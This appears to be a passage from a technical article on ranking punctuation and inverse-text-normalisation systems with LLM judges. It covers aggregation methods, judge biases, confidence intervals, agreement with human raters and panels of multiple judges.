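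In the example with "$25", each pair met ten times. Fitting the model gives these probabilities:

| Result | Share of rounds | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The Bradley–Terry model also puts B first, even though A beat B more often than not. At the best fit, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number, so when every pair has met equally often, the model ranks the systems in the same order as Borda points do.

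The model is more useful when systems have faced different opponents, because the fitted strengths account for how strong those opponents were. A system that wins 60% of its comparisons against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Systems often face different opponents on public leaderboards, where new systems keep joining, but this shouldn't happen in a punctuation test where the judge ranks every system on every sentence.

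With several judges, some may notice small differences that others miss. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γ for each judge *k*:

P(*i* beats *j* according to judge *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(βᵢ − βⱼ))

If two systems' strengths differ by 1, a judge with sensitivity γ = 2 picks the stronger one 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge with γ = 0 picks at random. The program estimates the strengths and sensitivities together, without human labels. Less sensitive judges have less influence on the result.

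In simulations with judges of different sensitivity, the new model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strength about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained it less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The new model's success is unsurprising because the researchers generated the data from it, but the ordinary model's failure shows that adding data can make a biased model's intervals less reliable.

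They also had ten judges compare 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The new model's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, but its score was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, with almost identical intervals, so this is little evidence that GPT-4 is better than Claude-v1.

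Xu, Tan and colleagues also report that the new model's intervals were about 5% narrower, but the two models' scores are on different scales. The new model's scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the ordinary model's from −0.82 to 1.11. As a share of its model's range, the average interval is wider with the new model, at 20% compared with 14%.

The extension makes no difference with a single judge like MinMo's. It also can't correct a preference that all the judges share. If nine judges out of ten prefer "$25" for no good reason, the model will probably treat the tenth as insensitive.

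### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

Another option is the Kemeny–Young ranking from permutation self-consistency, the order that disagrees least with all the rounds together. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) notes that it also works when some rankings are incomplete.

In the "$25" example, the order A, B, C agrees with six rounds and reverses two pairs in each of the other four, for a total of 8 disagreements. The order B, A, C has 10 disagreements, the order B, C, A has 12, and the other three orders have at least 18. A, B, C has the fewest, so A comes first, and it would still come first if the developer removed C. If one system beats each of the others in most rounds, this method always puts it first.

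However, this method produces only an order, so a developer can't tell whether A is far ahead or barely ahead. It also ignores B's perfect record against C. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 with three candidates to 40,320 with eight. The method seems better than points for one sentence, where the developer needs only a winner, but average points together with head-to-head win rates are more informative for a whole test set.

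### How much the method matters

Experiments suggest that the choice of method makes little difference when the comparisons are balanced. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested four methods on human votes: Bradley–Terry, the chess rating systems Elo and Glicko, and a Markov chain. Elo updates the scores after each comparison. The Markov chain follows imaginary walkers who tend to move from the loser of each comparison to the winner.

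In a dataset of 2,858 comparisons in which 11 models each appeared about equally often, all four rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher with a simple ranking by win rate. They also predicted the results of new comparisons almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.87 or 0.88.

The methods differed much more on Chatbot Arena, where some models had taken part in about 30 times as many comparisons as others. Elo predicted new results best, with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. But when head-to-head results implied an order for three models, Bradley–Terry preserved it 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo. Daynauth and colleagues found Elo unstable even after tuning, because its scores depend on the order of the comparisons. In a punctuation test, the order of the sentences has no meaning, so it shouldn't affect the scores.

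*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports a similar result with 50 items. Borda points, Bradley–Terry and a third method called Rank Centrality were nearly equal in accuracy and self-consistency. Accuracy depended much more on the quality of the comparisons than on the choice of method.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry models to judges' verdicts on summaries, using either the probability that the judge gave each candidate or just the more probable winner. Both versions would produce the same ranking if the probabilities were consistent with each other, but the rankings differed. For one small DeepSeek judge, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.36 using only the winners and 0.33 using the probabilities. Averaging probabilities can improve individual verdicts, as the section on scoring rounds describes, but it may not improve the ranking of systems.

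### Judges that go in circles

All these methods produce a consistent order, but a judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how often this happens when a judge compares three chatbots' answers in pairs. They ran the judges at temperature zero, showed them each pair in both orders with two calls per order, and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of instructions that produced circular preferences.

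| Quality of the three chatbots | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| Two close, one clearly worst | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| All three close | 8.5 | 20.9 |

If a judge picked the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes would be circles, or 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was fairly close to that. GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged MinMo, produced circles much less often, but its rate doubled when all three chatbots were close in quality, as good punctuation systems are likely to be.

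Position bias explains some of these circles. With GPT-4 Turbo, judging each pair in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer circles than using one random order. Some circles remained even on instructions where the order never changed the verdicts, perhaps because the judge applied different criteria to different pairs. For example, it might rank X above Y for its commas, Y above Z for its numbers, and Z above X for its capital letters. Allowing ties made both position bias and circles more common.

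When results were totalled over the whole test set, no circles remained among the 20 chatbots. Rankings based on win rate against a single baseline still depended on which baseline was used, and changing it left only 61% of the chatbots in the same place on average. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the Spearman correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers had a much larger effect, raising the same method's correlation from 0.854 to 0.964.

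A listwise judge can't produce a cycle in a single round, because it has to return an order, but several rounds combined can contain one. If three rounds give X, Y, Z, then Y, Z, X, then Z, X, Y, then X beats Y in two rounds, Y beats Z in two and Z beats X in two. Every system gets 3 Borda points, which looks like a three-way tie, and the cycle is visible only in the head-to-head counts.

### Confidence intervals

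Whichever method the developer uses, the result depends on which sentences happened to be in the test. Bootstrapping estimates how much. Suppose two systems' average points, after all rounds, differ by 1, 1, 0, −1 and 2 on five sentences, an average lead of 0.6. A program draws five sentences at random from these five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead:

| Sentences drawn | Differences | Average lead |
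|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 0, −1, −1, 2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 0, 0, −1, −1 | −0.2 |

The program repeats this several thousand times, sorts the leads, and removes the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining leads is a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which system is ahead. Five sentences are far too few in practice, but the procedure is the same for 500. It also works for Bradley–Terry strengths and Kemeny–Young rankings, which the program recalculates for each draw.

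The program has to draw whole sentences, with all their rounds and all the systems' points, rather than individual verdicts. Suppose a test has 100 sentences and three rounds, the difference in points has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge gives the same verdict in every round. The standard error is then 1/√100 = 0.10, and the 95% interval extends about 0.20 either side of the lead. Drawing from the 300 verdicts as if they were independent would give a standard error of 0.058 and a margin of 0.11, so a lead of 0.15 would wrongly look reliable.

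Bootstrap intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of sentences and the noise in the verdicts. Chatbot Arena's intervals extend only about two rating points on either side of each rating, but as Daynauth and colleagues point out, they don't guarantee how a model will perform against models it hasn't been compared with. Bootstrapping also can't reveal a judge's preference for one system's style, because that preference affects every resample.

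## How well the rankings match human judgement

A judge can give the same ranking in every order and every round and still be wrong. Shuffling and repetition leave *q*, a candidate's quality as the judge perceives it. One can split *q* into the quality that readers perceive (*h*) and the judge's own taste (*t*):

*q* = *h* + *t*

Averaging keeps both parts. If a judge tends to pick "$25" and readers have no preference, more rounds only make the judge's verdict more stable. A developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's to find out how large *t* is.

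### A taste for formatting

Soumik measured whether judges prefer markdown or plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in markdown (with headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, also chose between the versions for 30 of the questions.

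| | Style score, all pairs in both orders | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| The two annotators | – | 57% |

The annotators' choices correspond to a style score of about +0.13, close to GPT-4o's and far below those of the other four judges. But two people can't represent readers in general, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The 30 pairs may also exaggerate some of the gaps, because Llama's verdicts on them give a score of +0.70, well above its score for the full set.

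Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but for creative writing their scores were only +0.25 and 0. Soumik suggests that lists and headings may help readers of technical answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to +0.60 and Claude's to +0.49, which left most of the preference in place.

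Soumik advises developers to remove formatting differences before judging, or to tell the judge to ignore them. Neither works for punctuation, because the judge is ranking the form itself. Judges probably also favour some comma, dash and number styles that readers don't. This is an inference, because Soumik tested only markdown against prose, and the result doesn't show which comma style a judge would favour.

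A developer can still hold constant whatever isn't under test. In a ranking of number formats, for example, a program can strip the commas and full stops outside numbers from every candidate. The developer can also easily test the judge for a particular preference. To test for a preference about optional commas, the developer writes two versions of each of 50 sentences, differing only in one such comma, and shows each pair to the judge in both orders. If the house style allows both versions, a neutral judge should declare ties or split its votes about evenly between them.

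### Judges of speech transcripts

None of the three closest comparisons between LLM judges and people tests punctuation or ITN directly. Two are about whether a transcript has the right words and meaning, and the third is about rewriting speech as formal prose.

Li and Ray (2026), in *MU-BENCH*, collected 4,270 utterances from phone calls to an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compared each speech recogniser's transcripts with a reference and decided whether each contained a significant error, such as a changed meaning or a misspelt name. To check the judge, one native speaker of each language rated several recognisers' transcripts of 60 utterances. The raters scored 1,847 transcripts in total, in random order and without seeing the recognisers' names. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the raters was 0.779, with a 95% interval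 from 0.717 to 0.835. A rule that counted any remaining difference in wording as an error reached only 0.533.

These figures imply that the judge and the raters agreed on about 95% of the transcripts. Most transcripts had no significant error, though, and the judge found only 76% of the 263 errors that the raters considered significant. Only 0.3% of its verdicts changed when Li and Ray used a different random seed, so repeating the judgement would recover almost none of the errors it missed.

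Each language had only one rater, so the study can't show whether a second person would do better than 0.779. Before the judge scores a transcript, a language model also rewrites it in the reference's format, so that a correct number gets full credit in digits or in words. This removes the differences that matter most for inverse text normalisation.

Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, used HATS, a French dataset in which people chose the better of two incorrect transcripts. For each pair, the language models received both transcripts and a reference, then output their reasoning followed by their choice of transcript. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human choice.

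| Method | Pairs on which all annotators agreed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 78% |
| Best metric that compares meaning numerically | 90% | 73% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 60% |
| Word error rate | 63% | 49% |

The most quoted result, 92% to 94% agreement against 63% for word error rate, covers only the pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. Word error rate gave both transcripts the same score on 23% of those pairs, and breaking these ties at random would have raised its agreement to about 75%. Word error rate is a weak baseline in any case. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) also finds that other metrics match people's preferences better, and recommends character error rate.

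Bañeras-Roux and colleagues don't describe swapping or shuffling the transcripts. Their prompt labelled them A and B and included one worked example in which the answer was B, which might have encouraged the models to choose B. If A and B were the better transcript equally often, such a preference would have lowered agreement with human judgement, but the paper doesn't report how often each was better.

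The fall from 94% to 79% matters more for punctuation. Annotators often disagree about commas, and when they do, no judge can agree with all of them.

Liu and colleagues' SWAB benchmark, introduced in *Recording for Eyes, Not Echoing to Ears*, comes closest to measuring form. Three annotators ranked GPT-4, Qwen-Max and Qwen-14B rewrites of more than 200 paragraphs, and Liu and colleagues compared these rankings with GPT-4's scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for faithfulness to the original and 0.61 for formality, compared with human figures of 0.75 and 0.73.

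When three systems are ranked, a ranking that matches the human one exactly has a correlation of 1 with it, and a ranking with two neighbours swapped has a correlation of 0.5. If the published figures are averages over paragraphs, 0.75 could mean that GPT-4 matched half of the human rankings exactly and swapped one pair of neighbours in each of the others. A figure of 0.61 could mean that it matched about a fifth exactly and made one such swap in each of the others.

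GPT-4 therefore did as well as a person at judging meaning but worse at judging style, which is closer to punctuation. Even the lower figure may overstate how well it would compare good punctuation systems. The three systems differed widely in quality, with average faithfulness scores of 7.3, 6.0 and 3.7 in the main test, which made them easier to rank, and GPT-4 was judging its own rewrites.

The 2026 review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* cites a study of legal case summaries. The LLM judge's correlation with human ratings was between 0.27 and 0.30 for concrete features, but only 0.07 for clarity and coherence.

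### The Gemini punctuation judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that checked Cadence's test data, did assess punctuation itself. According to *Mark My Words*, the developers kept only the sentences, in English and 22 Indian languages, that Gemini gave an overall score of at least 4.5 out of 5. They report no comparison with human judgements, so it is unclear how many poor sentences Gemini accepted or how many good ones it rejected. The review of multilingual judges lists other papers that didn't evaluate their judge.

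The threshold may be less strict than it looks. Gemini gave each sentence six scores, including one for capitalisation, and a category got 5 if the sentence neither needed nor contained the relevant marks. The prompt allowed the overall score to be an average, so a sentence with 2 for commas and 5 for everything else could score 4.5 overall and stay in the test.

The filter could also carry Gemini's stylistic biases into the references. If Gemini is biased toward one of two acceptable comma styles, more sentences in that style pass the filter, and systems that use that style get higher F1 scores. This is also an inference, which the developers could test by having native speakers review a sample of accepted and rejected sentences.

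A Llama 3 model supplied the reference punctuation for the transcripts of spontaneous speech, and another language model approved it. Cadence was trained on text punctuated in the same way, which might favour it over older systems. Any advantage was probably modest, because Cadence's lead over its main rival was smaller on these transcripts (0.60 against 0.54) than on the written texts.

### Replacing the judge

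Developers often have to change judges, for example when providers retire old models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, four successive releases of MiniMax M2 and, for comparison, two models from other companies. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets. The table shows the effect of replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest.

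| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs with a misleadingly attractive answer) | 46% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena (pairs with human votes) | 63% | 69% |
| PandaLM (pairs with human labels) | 78% | 77% |
| Judge's Verdict (graded technical answers) | 60% | 53% |

The larger model was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM or Judge's Verdict. No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference. How well a judge does on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another, and judges haven't been tested on punctuation.

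Li and Ray also tried other judges on their rated transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's kappa at about half the price. Two smaller GPT-5.6 models had a lower kappa, 0.68, mainly because they missed more of the errors that people noticed.

More votes from the same judge are a poor substitute for a better one. Yang and colleagues found that five votes raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge kept making the same mistakes. To model this, they let the chance of a correct vote, *a*, vary from item to item. Its average is the judge's accuracy, and the correlation ρ between the errors of two votes is higher the more *a* varies. A majority of three votes is then correct with probability

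average of (3*a*² − 2*a*³) over all items

For a judge with an accuracy of 80%, and with *a* following the beta distribution that they used, this gives the following results:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.7 (about the level for MiniMax) | 80.5% |
| 0.95 (about the level for Qwen3) | 80.0% |

The first row is the earlier result for independent rounds. At a correlation of 0.95, the judge is nearly always right on about four fifths of the items and nearly always wrong on the rest, so voting can correct almost none of its errors. The model predicted the accuracy of the repeated votes to within two percentage points.

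### When several judges help

Votes from different models are more useful if the models make different mistakes. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then score all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10.

| Model that answered | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
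|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Which model ranks first depends on the judge. GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, Llama ranked Claude first, and Qwen ranked itself joint first, although the other four judges all ranked it last.

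Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score to the choice of judge. This figure overstates how much the choice of judge affects rankings, because much of the variance comes from some judges being stricter with every candidate. Gemini's score ranges from 8.02 to 9.88 across judges, but its score minus GPT-5.2's ranges only from −0.47 to +0.19.

Their method, CyclicJudge, shuffles the questions and gives them to the judges in rotation, which takes no more calls than using one judge throughout. In simulations with five calls per question, they counted how often the top model differed from the one that the full panel chose:

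| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for the whole test | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each call | 32.8% |
| All five judges on the same answer | 27.2% |
| Five judges in rotation, each on a new answer | 20.0% |

The rotation does better than having all five judges score the same answer because it samples more of each model's answers. A speech system that always returns the same transcript gives only one answer to sample, so for punctuation the two methods should be about equally good.

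The standard in this test is the panel's average opinion rather than human judgement, so it includes any taste the judges share. The mean of the five style scores in Soumik's test is +0.53, four times the annotators' figure. Yang and colleagues likewise found that juries of different models did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Using several judges helps most against tastes that only one of them has, such as a preference for its own answers.

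A team that can afford three rounds could therefore use three judges from different companies, once each, instead of one judge three times. It should also vary which judge gets which order:

| Sentence | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | Z, X, Y | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X |

Every sentence gets all three rotations, and so does every judge, so each judge's position bias cancels.

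### A small human check

A team can measure its judge's agreement with people in a few days. For a sense of scale, eleven people checked the judge's verdicts on 216 responses in *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, and two people labelled most of the items. Kappa was 0.63 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.56 between annotators. However, the annotators could see the judge's evidence for its verdicts, which may have swayed them towards its view.

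For punctuation and number formats, the check could go as follows:

1. Write down the house style, including the comma before "and" and when to use digits, and give the same rules to the annotators and the judge. Koluguri and colleagues' instructions, such as one to write numbers and symbols in spoken form, are a good model.
2. Draw 200 sentences at random from those on which the two leading systems differ.
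3. Have three people choose the better version or declare a tie. Hide the systems' names and the judge's verdicts, and put each pair in a new random order for each person.
4. Add about ten pairs in which one version has no punctuation, to catch people who aren't reading. Soumik had to exclude a volunteer who had chosen "Response 1" for all 30 pairs.
5. Calculate kappa between each two people, and between the judge and each person.

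At 45 seconds per sentence, this takes each person a little over two and a half hours.

Agreement between people is a reasonable benchmark for the judge. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues' best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for people, so it had room to improve. On the technical answers, its kappa was lower, at 0.62, but still above the 0.56 that people reached.

A judge can agree with people on most sentences and still be biased towards one system. Suppose that, out of 200 sentences, people prefer X on 100 and Y on 100, and the judge agrees with them on 160. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, the judge also rates the systems equal. If all 40 favour X, X wins by 140 to 60, with the same 80% agreement. A split of 27 to 13 or worse, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so it would be a good reason to suspect that the judge is biased.

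The team should then sort the disagreements by type. If most are about whether to write "$25" or "twenty-five dollars", a clearer rule in the prompt may fix them, and the team can check this on a new sample of sentences. If most are about optional commas that the annotators also disagreed on, they may not need fixing.

The labelled sentences are worth keeping because the team can test any replacement judge on them before switching. The team should also save the judges' raw answers. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for A and didn't record how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the result came from the judges.
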